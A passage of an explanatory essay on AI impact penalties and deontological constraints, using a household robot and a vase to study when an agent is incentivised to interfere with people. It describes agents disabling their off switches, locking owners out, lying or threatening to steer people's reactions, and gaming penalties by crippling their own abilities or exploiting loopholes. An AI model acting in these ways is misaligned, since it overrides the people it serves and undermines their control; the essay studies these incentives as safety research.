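If she would never use the option, allowing it earns 158 and the robot leaves her free. At p = 0.02, when she would give the vase away after about 50 steps on average, allowing it earns only 53. The two policies earn the same when p is about 0.006, or one gift in 170 steps. So a patient robot lets her keep the option of giving the vase away only if it expects that she will almost never use it.

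Heitzig and Potham found the same pattern when they analysed a robot that could disable its own off switches. The robot would generally leave a pause button working but disable a button that destroyed it, because a person who destroyed the robot would permanently lose its help. It would leave the destroy button working only if it estimated that she was very unlikely to press it. If it estimated that it was very useful to her, it might disable the pause button as well. Similarly, it would give a person the means to harm herself only if it estimated that she most probably wouldn't use them.

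They also have a reply about weighing people against each other. Their robot shifts power from one person to another only when this increases the combined total, so they think it unclear whether such shifts are undesirable. Proponents could add that any robot in a shared flat will affect several people's options, and that explicit weights at least let the designers see how the robot compares those people. That is a reason to choose the weights carefully when the robot decides between its own actions, such as which of two people to help first, but it doesn't show that the robot should apply the same weights to what the owner does with her vase.

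Changing whose options count fixes the errors about the locked cupboard and the high shelf, and an agent that shares a home with people should probably take their abilities into account for that reason alone. But the robot still has an incentive to stop the owner when she permanently gives up an option or takes one from her flatmate. It still compares numbers of options, and it counts her decision to give the vase away only as a loss.

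## Why does a duty about one's own conduct reject this interference?

Option-value reasoning can support stopping the owner, whether the options counted are the robot's or hers. Many people would still say that she may do what she likes with her own vase. Deontological theories in moral philosophy offer an explanation. They are built around rules that limit what each agent may do but do not require anyone to bring about as much good as possible.

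### Two instructions about vases

A designer could tell the robot "see that as few vases as possible are broken" or "do not break vases". While the robot is alone in the room, both instructions lead to the same behaviour. Now suppose two workmen are about to carry a wardrobe through the room and will knock over three vases. The first instruction gives the robot a reason to bolt the door, but the second doesn't, because the robot breaks nothing by letting them in.

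The robot might be able to block the doorway only by toppling a stand with another vase on it. The first instruction would then require toppling the stand, since one broken vase is better than three, while the second would forbid it.

The first instruction gives the robot an agent-neutral reason, a reason to want an outcome whoever brings it about. The second is an agent-relative constraint, a limit on what the robot may do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* quotes Philip Pettit's test, under which a reason is agent-relative if we can't state it in full without referring to the person whose reason it is. "A vase would break" refers to nobody, whereas "I would be breaking a vase" refers to the agent. Derek Parfit, who introduced both terms in 1984, wrote that an agent-neutral theory gives everyone the same aims. If everyone followed the first instruction, the robot,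 the owner and the workmen would all have a reason to police one another.

Thomas Nagel adopted Parfit's terms in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), where he imagines a car accident after which you could get your injured friends to hospital sooner by twisting a child's arm. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the case is meant to show that part of your strong reason not to twist the arm is that you would be the one doing it. If you had to choose between getting your friends to hospital and preventing someone else from twisting a child's arm, you would clearly help your friends. The child suffers equally in both cases, so the suffering alone can't explain why your reason not to twist the arm yourself is so much stronger than your reason to stop someone else.

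Robert Nozick made a similar distinction about rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Pomona College's *Nozick on Rights* gives the example of a sheriff who can save ten innocent people from dying in a riot by executing one innocent person. If the sheriff's goal is to minimize the total number of rights violations, he should carry out the execution. According to LibreTexts' *Anarchy, State, and Utopia (Robert Nozick)*, Nozick called this goal a "utilitarianism of rights". He rejected it and treated rights as side constraints, which limit how anyone may pursue a goal, rather than as a goal themselves. His main argument was that the sacrificed person has only one life and gets nothing in return for losing it.

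Like a utilitarianism of rights, an initial-state penalty adds up bad events regardless of who causes them. But it adds up lost options rather than rights violations, so the robot may stop someone even when nobody's rights are at stake.

### Two separate claims

"Do not break vases" gives the robot no reason to stop the workmen, but it doesn't forbid the robot from stopping them either. A robot with only this duty would be indifferent to whether it stopped them, and would bolt the door if doing so saved one step on the way to its charger. To explain what is wrong with that, we need a second claim, that stopping a person itself needs a justification because it restricts her.

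Each claim can hold without the other. The table shows what the robot does in each combination.

| | Restricting her needs no justification | Restricting her needs a justification |
|---|---|---|
| The robot has no reason to prevent the change | It is indifferent, so any small convenience can decide the matter | It leaves her alone |
| The robot has a reason to prevent the change | It stops her | It stops her only if the reason is strong enough |

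Krakovna and colleagues' definition of an interference incentive matches only the first claim. A robot that earns the same reward whether or not it blocks the owner has no interference incentive, but it might still block her.

The second claim can restrain an agent that has a reason to interfere. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) applies this to an AI system with a shutdown button. The system prefers that nobody press the button, because it can't pursue its goals once it is off. But it has a duty not to interfere with anyone who wants to press the button, and a duty to shut down when someone presses it. Barrington contrasts this with proposals that try to make the system exactly indifferent to whether someone presses the button, which has proved very hard. A robot could likewise prefer that the vase stay in the room and still have a duty not to hold the owner back.

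Philosophers often support the second claim with a distinction between doing harm and allowing it. In a typical pair of examples from *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D'Alessandro 2024), it seems wrong to take one person's organs to save three others, but permissible to leave one person to drown in order to save three, even though one person dies and three live in both cases. Philippa Foot, in *Killing and Letting Die* (1984), traced the difference to two kinds of right. People have a right against interference and sometimes a right to others' help, but interfering usually takes more to justify than withholding help. Warren Quinn argued in 1989 that a person's body and life are properly hers only if she has a say over what others do to them, even when those others could do more good by ignoring her.

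On Foot's and Quinn's view, the robot needs a stronger justification for holding the owner's arm than for letting her break her vase, because holding her arm does something to her, whereas standing by allows a loss.

It is sometimes unclear whether an agent has caused a harm or only allowed it. Suppose the robot has been steadying a loose shelf and lets go to answer the door. Foot treated removing an obstacle as one way of allowing something to happen, so on her account the robot may only have allowed the vases to fall. But if its job was to hold up the shelf, most people would blame it for the broken vases.

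A different argument for the second claim starts from what the owner may do. Most people think she may keep her vase in a cupboard even if a museum would make better use of it. Scheffler (1994), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, calls such a permission an agent-centred prerogative. The permission would be worth little to her if anyone who knew of a better use were allowed to take the vase from her. Scheffler accepted the prerogative but doubted that anyone had found a good rationale for constraints on harming people, so the step from her permission to a constraint on others remains controversial.

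### Four cases

The table compares the two goals with a robot's duties not to damage other people's things, not to restrict people without good reason, and to help someone in serious danger.

| What is about to happen | Goal of as few broken vases as possible | Initial-state penalty | Duties about the robot's own conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner moves her vase | no reason to stop her | little or no reason to stop her | leave her alone |
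| The owner smashes her vase | stop her | stop her | leave her alone |
| A visitor smashes someone else's vase | stop him | stop him | may stop him |
| A person is seriously hurt | no reason to help | depends on whether the injury heals | must help if it can |

In the first case, the owner wrongs nobody and loses nothing. The robot breaks no duty by letting her move the vase, and holding on to the vase would restrict her for no good reason.

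In the second case, suppose the owner smashes the vase because she is tired of it. The loss is permanent, but nobody else has a claim to the vase. The Fraser Institute's *Theory of Rights* (2022) describes Nozick's view as being that morality comes into play when we consider our interactions with others. Even a utilitarianism of rights gives the robot no reason to stop her, because she violates no one's rights by smashing her own vase. So someone can reject side constraints and still think the robot should leave her alone. The verdict would change if she had borrowed the vase, or if a child were standing where the pieces would land.

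The visitor in the third case has no right to smash the vase, so the robot needs much less justification to stop him. Nozick's ban on aggression makes an exception for self-defence, and most people would extend it to defending others and, to a lesser degree, their property. The robot could hold on to the vase or step between it and the visitor, but it shouldn't break his arm. If the owner may have asked him to smash the vase, the robot should find out first.

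Giving a robot the permissions of a human bystander calls for some caution. Eggert (2023), in *Autonomised harming*, points out that artificial agents lack rights and duties, which we use to decide when one person may harm another. The robot's "duties" may therefore be shorthand for limits that its designers have a duty to build in. Someone would also have to give the robot permission to stop the visitor, most plausibly the owner, who could ask it to guard her vase.

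An initial-state penalty can't distinguish the second case from the third, because in both the vase starts on the table and ends in pieces on the floor. The owner has a right to smash it and the visitor doesn't, but neither the starting state nor the final state contains that difference unless the designers put it there.

In the fourth case, a heavy shelf with the vase on it is about to fall on a man. The robot can push the shelf aside, but the vase will break. An absolute rule against breaking vases would forbid this, so a sensible set of duties has to let some outweigh others. D'Alessandro describes W. D. Ross's theory as working this way. Ross thought that the duty not to harm is generally stronger than the duty to benefit, but the benefit of saving a man from serious injury is much larger than the harm of breaking a vase.

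The penalty handles this case badly. Suppose the vase can be whole or broken and the man well or injured, and the robot can reach all four resulting states from the starting state. If the man's injury is permanent, the robot can no longer reach two of the four states, so the undiscounted relative reachability penalty is 2/4. A broken vase also rules out two states and carries the same penalty, so the robot is indifferent between saving the man and saving the vase. If the man's injury heals in six weeks, the robot can still reach all four states and the penalty is zero, so the robot saves the vase.

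So a robot with these duties does intervene in some cases, including the last one, where the goal about vases gives it no reason to.

### Stopping someone for her own good

The second case assumed that the owner knew what she was doing. Suppose instead that she is about to throw a box into a skip and doesn't know that her vase is inside. The robot could stop her without going against anything she wants.

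John Stuart Mill made this argument in *On Liberty* (1859) about a man about to walk onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, Mill thought, a bystander may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires and he doesn't desire to fall into the river. Mill added that if the bridge is only risky, the bystander should warn the man and let him decide. By the same reasoning, the robot may catch the box if it has no time to speak. Once it has told the owner about the vase, it should let her throw the box away if she still wants to.

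Defenders of mild paternalism would go further. Suppose the owner has just had a row with the friend who gave her the vase, and she picks it up to smash it. She knows all the facts, but the robot has seen her regret this kind of thing before. If it holds the vase for ten minutes, she loses ten minutes at most, but she can't repair a smashed vase. She may well thank the robot tomorrow. Friends do this for each other, and few people would call it a serious wrong.

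Nozick would object to this interference. According to LibreTexts, he believed that people may do anything to themselves, or let others do it to them. If the owner has authority over her vase, that authority must include decisions that turn out badly, because otherwise she could exercise it only when the robot agreed with her.

The case for holding the vase is strongest when the owner has agreed to it beforehand, for instance by telling the robot not to let her smash things when she is angry. The robot is then acting on her own decision. Without that agreement, it is comparing her present judgment with its prediction of what she will think tomorrow. A friend can make that comparison because he knows her well and she can tell him to leave. The comparison is harder to defend when it is made by a machine that may misread her and is stronger than she is. A warning is usually enough, and it leaves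 her free to act.

None of this supports the initial-state penalty, which is the same whether the owner is mistaken or not.

### Why refuse to break one vase to save three?

The robot that refuses to topple the stand lets the workmen break three vases when it could have limited the damage to one. If broken vases are bad enough that the robot may not break one, it seems strange to forbid it from reducing their number. Philosophers call this the paradox of deontology, and it is much harder to dismiss when lives are at stake. Bruns (2021), in *The Paradox of Deontology*, imagines that you could murder your rich uncle and give his money to charity. You shouldn't, even if James will otherwise murder two of his own uncles for the same purpose, which would be worse than one murder.

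Bruns divides the paradox into two puzzles. The first is about rationality. Whatever makes murder wrong also seems to make fewer murders better than more, so how can it be rational to refuse? The second is about value. Even if the agent has a coherent reason to refuse, how can that reason matter more than the people who will die?

One reply is that morality gives each of us a special responsibility for what we do ourselves. This answers the first puzzle, because "I must not murder" is a different aim from "there must be few murders", and killing your uncle doesn't serve it. It answers the second less well, because someone who lets two people die to keep his record clean seems to care about the wrong thing.

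Frances Kamm's reply starts from the potential victim. If you were permitted to kill one person to prevent two killings, then others would be permitted to kill anyone for that purpose. On Kamm's view, the constraint expresses a status that all people have, which she calls inviolability. James violates his uncles' inviolability when he murders them, but they still have it. If morality permitted you to kill your uncle, none of them would ever have had it. Bruns defends a version of this reply but concedes that it faces its own form of the second puzzle, since a critic can ask why this status should matter more than what happens to people.

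The philosopher Christine Korsgaard questions the distinction that both sides use. She argues that values of this kind arise from relations between people, rather than belonging to one agent or to the world at large. On this view, your reason not to twist the child's arm comes from the child, who can object to what you are doing to her.

Kamm's and Korsgaard's replies fit the robot better than the first reply does. The robot shouldn't hold the owner back, because she has the standing to decide about her own life and belongings. It would be odd to say that the robot should leave her alone for the sake of its own moral record.

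Constraints also need not be absolute. D'Alessandro describes moderate views on which the reasons against harming someone are much stronger than the reasons for providing an equal benefit, but not infinitely stronger. On such a view, you may not kill one person to save one other, but perhaps you may kill one to save a million. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) criticizes Nozick for moving from the claim that morality constrains us to some extent to the claim that it constrains us entirely. For vases, a low threshold for overriding the constraint seems right. If the robot could save a hundred vases by breaking one cheap vase whose owner would be compensated, few people would want it to refuse.

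The paradox arises only where breaking a constraint would prevent other violations. The owner who smashes her own vase violates no constraint, so the paradox gives no reason to stop her, even to someone who concludes from it that we should simply minimize violations. To justify stopping her, that person would have to hold that losing an option is bad in itself, regardless of who owned it and what the owner wanted.

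### Rewriting the duty as something to maximize

A reinforcement learning agent maximizes reward, and some philosophers think the gap between maximizing and following a constraint is smaller than it looks. James Dreier observed in 1993 that we can count whatever is relevant about an act under a moral theory among the act's consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, we say "that a promise has been broken is a bad consequence". Douglas Portmore later claimed that every remotely plausible moral theory has a counterpart that requires agents to bring about the best outcome and gives the same verdict on every act. Philosophers call this rewriting consequentializing.

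*Going Algorithmic*, a chapter on the technique, divides it into two steps. The first, from Dreier, is to count everything that would be true if the agent performed the act as part of the outcome, including the fact that the agent performed it. This step isn't enough, because if a broken promise is simply bad, you should break one of yours whenever that lets someone else keep two. Making your promises more valuable doesn't help, because the other person would then have to break his promises so that you could keep yours.

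The second step therefore gives each agent its own scale of value. An outcome in which you keep your promise is better relative to you, and one in which he keeps his is better relative to him. "Better relative to you" means that the outcome ranks higher from your standpoint, whether or not you benefit from it.

We can apply this to the robot and the workmen with invented numbers.

| How the robot scores broken vases | Topple the stand (robot breaks 1) | Bolt the door (nobody breaks any) | Do nothing (workmen break 3) |
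|---|---|---|---|
| −1 for every vase | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| −10 for each vase the robot breaks, 0 for others | −10 | 0 | 0 |

With the first scoring, the robot bolts the door if it can and topples the stand if it can't. With the second, it never topples the stand, but bolting the door scores the same as doing nothing. The second scoring therefore captures only the first of the two claims. To capture the other, the designers would have to add a term, such as −5 whenever the robot restricts a person without a good enough reason, and someone would have to define what counts as good enough.

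A goal doesn't become a constraint on the agent just because the penalty for missing it is very large. *Bounded Morality* (2026) models duties as limits on which plans an agent may consider, and assigns a value of minus infinity to any plan that breaks a rule. A rule that the robot must not break a vase allows it to let the workmen through, but under a rule that no vase may break, doing nothing scores minus infinity, so the robot has to stop them by whatever permitted means it can find.

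Consequentializing also has trouble with tradeoffs over time. Suppose the robot will break two vases tomorrow unless it breaks one today. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, breaking one today scores −10 and waiting scores −19.8, so the robot breaks one today. Many deontological theories would forbid this, just as they forbid breaking one promise now to keep two later. *Going Algorithmic* notes that consequentializers handle such cases by making value relative to times as well as agents. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent, however, adds up its rewards over time, so it trades its present violations against its future ones.

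A reward can represent a duty about the agent's own conduct only if it depends on who did what. The initial-state penalty doesn't, though a different baseline may supply some information about who did what.

Even with the right reward, an agent could learn the wrong aim. If only the robot ever breaks vases in training, both scorings rank its behaviour in the same order. The robot could then learn the aim of keeping vases whole, and nobody would notice until it met someone who wanted to smash one. To prevent this, the training environment would need to include other people who break things, and the robot would have to lose reward for wrongly stopping them.

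### Constraints for AI systems

Barrington argues for giving AI systems absolute constraints as a safeguard. If a system concludes that it should kill millions of people, it is far more likely to have the wrong goals than to have discovered a good reason, and a constraint would stop it in either case.

A well-known problem for absolute constraints is that nearly every act has some small chance of causing serious harm. Barrington's solution is to give each act two scores. The first measures the expected seriousness of the agent's violations of duty, rounded to the nearest unit, and the second measures the expected value of the results. The agent compares acts on the first score and uses the second only to break ties. The tiny risk of killing someone on a drive to the shops rounds to zero, so the agent may drive.

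This produces an agent that doesn't maximize expected value, as Barrington shows with an example. Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber, and only one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is in place, many other people will die unless he shoots. Otherwise, pulling the trigger only frightens her. Ronnie's duty would forbid him to pull the trigger if he knew the chamber was loaded, and he would have no reason to pull it if he knew the chamber was empty. But when he doesn't know, the 1% risk of shooting her may round to zero, in which case he should pull the trigger to prevent the deaths.

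This is largely compatible with the consequentializers' view, despite the apparent conflict, if an outcome can include the risk that the agent took. Suppose a painkiller has a 50% chance of killing the patient. An ordinary agent gets a reward when the drug cures the headache and a large penalty when the patient dies. Under Barrington's proposal for training, an agent with constraints should get a penalty for prescribing the drug even when it works. This agent can still maximize its reward, because the reward depends on what it did and what it risked as well as on the result.

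Barrington also suggests training two modules, one that looks for the plan with the most reward and another that vetoes any plan with too great a risk of breaking a duty. Designers could combine this with an impact penalty and have the second module reject any plan to hold the owner back, however much it would reduce the penalty. But Barrington acknowledges that such a system would be motivated to find loopholes, so its designers would have to specify its duties precisely. For example, the first module might choose a plan to hide the vase before the owner came in, or to tell her that it was already broken. The system would have less reason to look for loopholes if its designers also removed the penalty's incentive to interfere.

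D'Alessandro is more sceptical that deontological principles would make AI systems safe. His main example is an AI that thinks it is wrong to create new people, because their lives will contain both happiness and suffering, and causing suffering can be justified only by a much larger amount of happiness. If the AI's principles are agent-relative, he writes, it presumably wouldn't eliminate humanity to stop people from having children. But he describes two ways in which it could still restrict people.

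The first concerns the AI's own future conduct. A rule such as "ensure that you do not kill innocent people" could lead an agent to take precautions now against what it will do later. If the AI expects people to use it to create vast numbers of new beings, it may disable those people first. In the vase example, a robot that expects its owner to order it to clear out her china cupboard tomorrow might lock her out of the control room today. The same trade between present and future violations appeared in the scoring above. D'Alessandro notes that some deontologists accept this trade, while others allow an agent to reduce its future violations only by permissible means.

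The second route starts from the idea that an agent who takes a rule seriously should also prefer that others follow it. It would be strange to believe that killing innocent people is wrong and not care how many people do it. An AI that reasoned this way might try to get others to follow the rule by any means its own rules permitted. Persuasion seems permissible, but a highly persuasive AI could do great damage with it. For example, a robot with the same attitude to vases might never touch the owner but still pester her until she gave up.

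D'Alessandro's catastrophic examples assume a powerful AI with unusual moral conclusions, so they don't show that an ordinary household robot with a few simple duties would be dangerous. But both routes show why "do not break vases" is not enough. The robot also needs the second claim, that restricting a person requires a justification, and must apply it to locked doors and relentless pressure as well as physical force.

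If designers tried to settle the matter with an absolute rule against restricting anyone, that rule could conflict with the agent's duty to help. If the robot could save the man from the falling shelf only by dragging him out of the way, the rule would forbid what the duty requires. D'Alessandro warns more generally that adding a safety rule to other duties can leave an agent with no coherent way to follow them all.

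## Do inaction baselines put that duty into a reward function?

Inaction baselines put only part of the duty into a reward function. They compare the actual world with the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing. If the owner takes her vase home in both, the penalty doesn't count the missing vase, so the robot has no reason to stop her. But the duty also requires a justification for restricting a person, and an inaction baseline doesn't include that requirement.

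### Filtering out what would have happened anyway

Krakovna and colleagues built this comparison into their future-task method in 2020. Suppose the agent has acted for T steps and is now in state s. Let the default policy, such as doing nothing, run from the start for the same number of steps, and call the result s′. Now pick a possible future task, which is to reach some goal state, and imagine two agents setting off for it. One starts from s and needs n steps, and a reference agent starts from s′ and needs n′ steps. Whichever arrives first waits for the other. The reward for the task is

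γ^max(n, n′)

With γ = 0.99, the agent earns 0.99⁵, about 0.951, for a goal that is three steps from s′ and five from s. If the agent were only one step away, it would earn 0.99³, about 0.970, because it would still have to wait for the reference agent. It therefore gains nothing from being closer to the goal than it would have been by default. If the reference agent can never reach the goal, n′ is infinite and the reward is zero whatever the agent does, which is how the filter removes tasks that need the sushi.

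The proof that this removes interference incentives in a deterministic world is short. The larger of n and n′ is at least n′, and γ is less than 1, so

γ^max(n, n′) ≤ γ^n′

An agent that follows the default policy is in s′ itself at every step. For that agent n equals n′, and it earns exactly γ^n′. The default policy therefore earns the most that any policy could earn, on every task and at every step. Adding up over tasks and steps, with the same weights for all policies, gives

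W_π(s₀) ≤ W_π′(s₀)

for every policy π, where π′ is the default. An interference incentive exists only if some policy does better than the default, so here there is none.

In the earlier two-state example, where both later tasks were equally likely, the agent earned 0.495β for letting the owner take her vase and about 0.985β for keeping it in the room. The filter removes the task that needs the vase in the room, because nobody can complete it from the default state. With the filter, keeping the vase earns only 0.490β, slightly less than letting her take it, because the agent would be one step late for the other task.

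This reward creates the same incentives as truncated relative reachability with the initial inaction baseline. For each goal, its penalty is max(γ^n′ − γ^n, 0), which equals γ^n′ − γ^max(n, n′). The second term, γ^max(n, n′), is the reward for that goal. The agent can't change γ^n′, so it can lower the penalty only by raising the reward.

### A premise about responsibility

The argument that people may want the agent to do other tasks later doesn't justify the filter, and on its own would support the unfiltered reward. If a later task needs the vase, the agent will fail at it whether it broke the vase itself or the owner gave it away. In the two-state example, an agent that lets the owner give the vase away loses about half the reward it could have earned on later tasks.

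Krakovna and colleagues give a different reason for the filter, which is that the agent doesn't cause the default outcomes, so they aren't side effects of its actions. In a comment under the 2020 post on baselines, Vika considered a case where the agent is never deployed and a person dies, and wrote that "it's not the agent's responsibility". This claim about responsibility is much like the philosophers' claim that each agent's duties concern its own conduct.

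Option value doesn't fully justify the filter. The diner's hunger suggests that nobody will need the sushi later, but the filter also ignores losses caused by the wind or a toddler, which aren't evidence of what anyone wants. A filter based on evidence would have to distinguish these cases.

Another commenter asked whether a baseline should include a value judgment, since the default is sometimes what should happen and sometimes a death that someone ought to prevent. Vika answered that the baseline represents only what happens by default, and that specifying what should happen usually requires human input for each environment, which impact measures try to avoid. This is a fair reason for keeping the penalty simple, but the duty to help someone in danger then has to come from somewhere else, because the filter gives the robot no reason to push a falling shelf away from a man.

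### The vase example again

Suppose again that the owner permanently removes her vase during the first step unless the robot blocks her. The vase can be on its shelf (H), on another shelf (S) or gone (G). With an initial inaction baseline, the reference state after that step is G. If the robot does nothing, the actual state is also G, so the penalty is zero.

If the robot blocks her, the vase stays at H, and the robot can still reach all three states from there. The table lists the undiscounted penalty per step, before multiplying by β.

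| Relative reachability, measured from G | Do nothing | Block her |
|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 0 | −2/3 |
| Truncated | 0 | 0 |
| Absolute differences | 0 | 2/3 |

The first row shows that an inaction baseline isn't enough by itself. Without truncation, the baseline again has no effect on what the robot chooses, so the robot maximizes its own options and earns a bonus for blocking the owner. To remove the incentive to block the owner, the penalty must also stop rewarding the robot for having more options than it would have had by default.

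By blocking her, the robot keeps two states that it would otherwise have lost. The truncated formula ignores gains, so blocking her and leaving her alone both incur a penalty of zero.

But then even a small advantage to the task can decide whether the robot blocks her. If bolting the door saves the robot a step on the way to its charger and that step is worth 0.1 points, the robot bolts the door. Raising β makes no difference, because the penalty it multiplies is zero. With a reachability discount of 0.9, blocking incurs a penalty of 0.033β per step, since the robot would need one step to get rid of the vase itself. At γ = 0.99 this adds up to about 3.3β, so the robot still blocks her if it gains more than that.

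Absolute differences discourage blocking much more strongly. The total penalty for keeping the vase in the room is about 66β, the same as the initial-state baseline's penalty for letting her take it. This looks closer to the second part of the duty, but the formula measures what the robot can reach, not how much it restricts her. If a cat were about to knock the vase off its shelf, saving the vase would incur the same 66β. And if the owner only wanted to move her vase to the other shelf, the robot could stop her without penalty, because it can reach all three states from either shelf.

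The gridworld results can't show how much this matters, because interfering with the sushi or the pallet would not have helped the agents with their tasks. To test whether a truncated penalty restrains an agent, researchers would need a gridworld where the diner's plate blocks the agent's path to its goal.

### When the default depends on chance

The proof assumes a deterministic world, in which an agent that does nothing ends up in the same state as the reference run. Now suppose a visitor knocks over the vase 10% of the time. Krakovna and colleagues' algorithm draws the chance events in the reference run separately from those that actually happen, so the visitor may knock over the vase in the reference run but not in reality, or the reverse.

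This example covers only future tasks that need an intact vase, and it ignores discounting. The robot earns the reward for such a task only if the vase is intact both in its own world and in the reference run.

| What the robot does | Intact in its own world | Intact in the reference run | Intact in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Keeps the visitor out | 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

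Keeping the visitor out earns the agent 0.09 more, so it again has an incentive to interfere. Without the filter, that incentive would be 0.10. In general, if the visitor breaks the vase with probability p, the incentive is p without the filter and p(1 − p) with it. The filter removes all of the incentive when the breakage is certain, but only a tenth of it when the chance is 10%.

Fixing the random seed solves this in a simulator. The visitor then stumbles in both runs or in neither, and the robot earns 0.90 whether or not it keeps her out. It earns nothing if it breaks the vase itself.

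Outside a simulator, a stepwise baseline that compares expected values is more practical. From the same state, the robot works out how well it could expect to pursue each goal after a given action and after doing nothing. The penalty for doing nothing is then exactly zero, however chance events turn out. For the goal of putting flowers in the vase, the expected value after doing nothing is 0.9. Breaking the vase therefore incurs a penalty of 0.9, while keeping the visitor out incurs 0.1 with absolute differences and zero with truncation.

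This method has the drawback of comparing odds instead of individual outcomes. Suppose the visitor would break the vase 10% of the time, and the robot takes it out of the visitor's reach and carries it, also dropping it 10% of the time. The odds of a broken vase are unchanged, so the penalty is zero. Yet in most of the cases where the robot drops the vase, the visitor would have left it intact.

### People who react to the agent

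An initial inaction baseline contains only what people would have done if the agent had never acted. Suppose the robot tidies the flat, and the owner then decides the shelf would look better empty and gives her vase away. In the baseline, the flat is still untidy and the vase is still on the shelf. The robot therefore receives the full penalty for her decision and has the same reason to stop her as under the initial-state baseline.

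Alexander Turner named this tendency clinginess in 2018 and tried to remove it by changing what the comparison holds fixed. In one version of his proposal, the agent does nothing in the imagined world, but the person behaves there as she would after seeing the agent carry out its plan. The owner then gives the vase away in both worlds, so her decision no longer counts against the robot.

But the penalty also leaves out anything else she does because of the robot. If the vase is in its way, the robot can tell her that the vase is worthless and wait for her to throw it out. Turner concluded that there may be a basic trade-off. A penalty that counts people's reactions as the agent's impact gives the agent a reason to control those reactions, but a penalty that leaves them out lets the agent get people to do the damage.

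The trade-off is hard to escape. Suppose the robot could tell the owner truthfully that her vase is cracked, tell her falsely that it is cracked, or threaten her. She would throw the vase out in each case, but would keep it if the robot said nothing. The penalty is the same for all three remarks if it counts her reaction, and zero for all three if it doesn't. Yet most people would hold the robot responsible after the lie and the threat but not after the honest warning. Turner doubted that anyone could separate coercion from ordinary influence without making value judgments.

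Counting reactions may be less dangerous than it sounds when the agent would have to do something drastic to prevent them. An agent that locked people up to stop them from reacting would move the world far from a baseline in which they go about their day, so it might do better by keeping its influence on them small. This doesn't help the owner who wants to give her vase away, because holding on to the vase is a minor act and brings the world closer to the baseline.

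A stepwise baseline with inaction rollouts does better here. If the rollouts predict how the owner will react, the robot receives the penalty for her reaction as soon as it tidies the flat or speaks to her. When she later picks up the vase, the baseline already includes her leaving with it. Stopping her wouldn't cancel the earlier penalty, so the robot has no reason to try.

This solution depends on good predictions. The robot isn't penalized for a reaction that its model fails to predict, so it has some reason to prefer plans whose effects on people are hard to foresee. It also gets the same penalty for an honest warning as for a lie with the same result, so it may not tell anyone about the crack.

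### What counts as doing nothing?

Krakovna and colleagues assume a default policy is given and leave the choice of one to later work. That choice can greatly affect whether an agent is penalized for interfering with people. Suppose a robot unlocks the front door at eight every morning for the cleaner. If the default is to take no action, the door stays locked, so keeping the cleaner out has no impact. But if the default is the robot's usual routine, keeping her out departs from it.

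A baseline in which the agent was never switched on doesn't settle the matter either. The owner might then have bought a different robot, and the baseline would include whatever that robot did to her flat. Designers usually have in mind a world where the robot is absent and nobody reacts to its absence, but that isn't a prediction of what would happen.

One solution is to replace inaction with a more sensible default. In a comment under Vika's post, Turner suggested training a simpler policy for this purpose, so that the baseline would encode what normally happens. In the cleaner's case, that policy would unlock the door. But someone has to decide which habits the policy should include. If the designers include unlocking doors for people and standing aside when they want to pass, then the default policy already contains much of the duty, and the penalty only discourages the robot from departing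 from that policy.

### Effects already under way

A person who leaves a door open is usually responsible for the damage the wind then causes. Krakovna and colleagues use this case against the stepwise baseline. An agent has to open the front door to go to a shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. A stepwise baseline with rollouts predicts the breakage and penalizes the agent when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to go back and close it. In a more serious version from Vika's post, an agent has accelerated a car, and doing nothing now means driving through a red light into a pedestrian.

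The initial inaction baseline handles both cases, because the vase would be whole and the pedestrian alive if the agent had never acted. But it can also give the agent a reason to undo what it was asked to do, which researchers call offsetting. For example, an owner might ask the robot to fetch her vase from a high shelf. Once the robot has earned its reward by handing her the vase, it has a reason to take the vase from her and put it back, so this baseline too can lead the robot to interfere with her.

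Krakovna and colleagues propose relying on the task reward here. If the robot earns reward for as long as the owner has her vase, and not only when it hands the vase over, it will lose reward by taking the vase back. Another remedy, discussed under Vika's post, suits tasks that earn rewards only occasionally. It resets the inaction baseline to start from the current state each time the agent earns a reward, so the owner already has the vase in the new baseline.

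### Paying to restrict its own choices

A penalty that depends on the agent's abilities can also give the agent a reason to reduce those abilities. Stuart Armstrong's forum post *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* (2020) calls an agent time-inconsistent if it would give up some reward now to limit its own choices later. Such an agent's current preferences differ from its future ones.

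Suppose the penalty uses attainable utility and every goal in the set requires the robot to pick something up. The robot has to cross the flat and press a button. On the way it comes within reach of many objects, which changes how well it could pursue those goals, so it incurs a penalty of 0.5 at each of 20 steps. If it can lock its own gripper first, for a single penalty of 3, nothing it does afterwards affects its ability to pick things up, and its total penalty falls from 10 to 3.

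An absolute penalty protects the owner only as long as stopping her changes what the robot could do. With its gripper locked, the robot could park in the doorway and stop her from leaving without affecting its score on any of the goals.

A follow-up post, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, traces the problem to deviation measures that ask what the agent could achieve with its best policy, rather than to the inaction baseline. On this view, a measure that doesn't depend on the agent's abilities would avoid the formal inconsistency, though the post adds that this may help less than it seems. A formally consistent agent wouldn't want to change its future self's actions, but it might put its future self in a state where some actions were unavailable, which has nearly the same effect.

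### Removing the incentive to control a person

Impact penalties try to keep the world close to a reference state. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) instead train the agent so that it earns no reward by controlling the parts of the world they mark as "delicate". A part is delicate if it is hard to say what reward it should earn and easy for an agent to do harm by deliberately changing it. Their main example is a user's preferences.

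Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram, with arrows from the agent's action to the things it affects and from those things to the reward. An agent can have an incentive to control something only if a path runs from its action through that thing to its reward, so they cut the arrows from the action to the delicate part. They score an action by calculating the reward it would bring if the delicate part behaved as it would under a default action.

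In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short way, and the agent can push him into a river. An ordinary agent pushes him and takes the short way. An agent with the path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person stayed on the path no matter what the agent does. Pushing him gains nothing, so it goes the long way. If he falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way.

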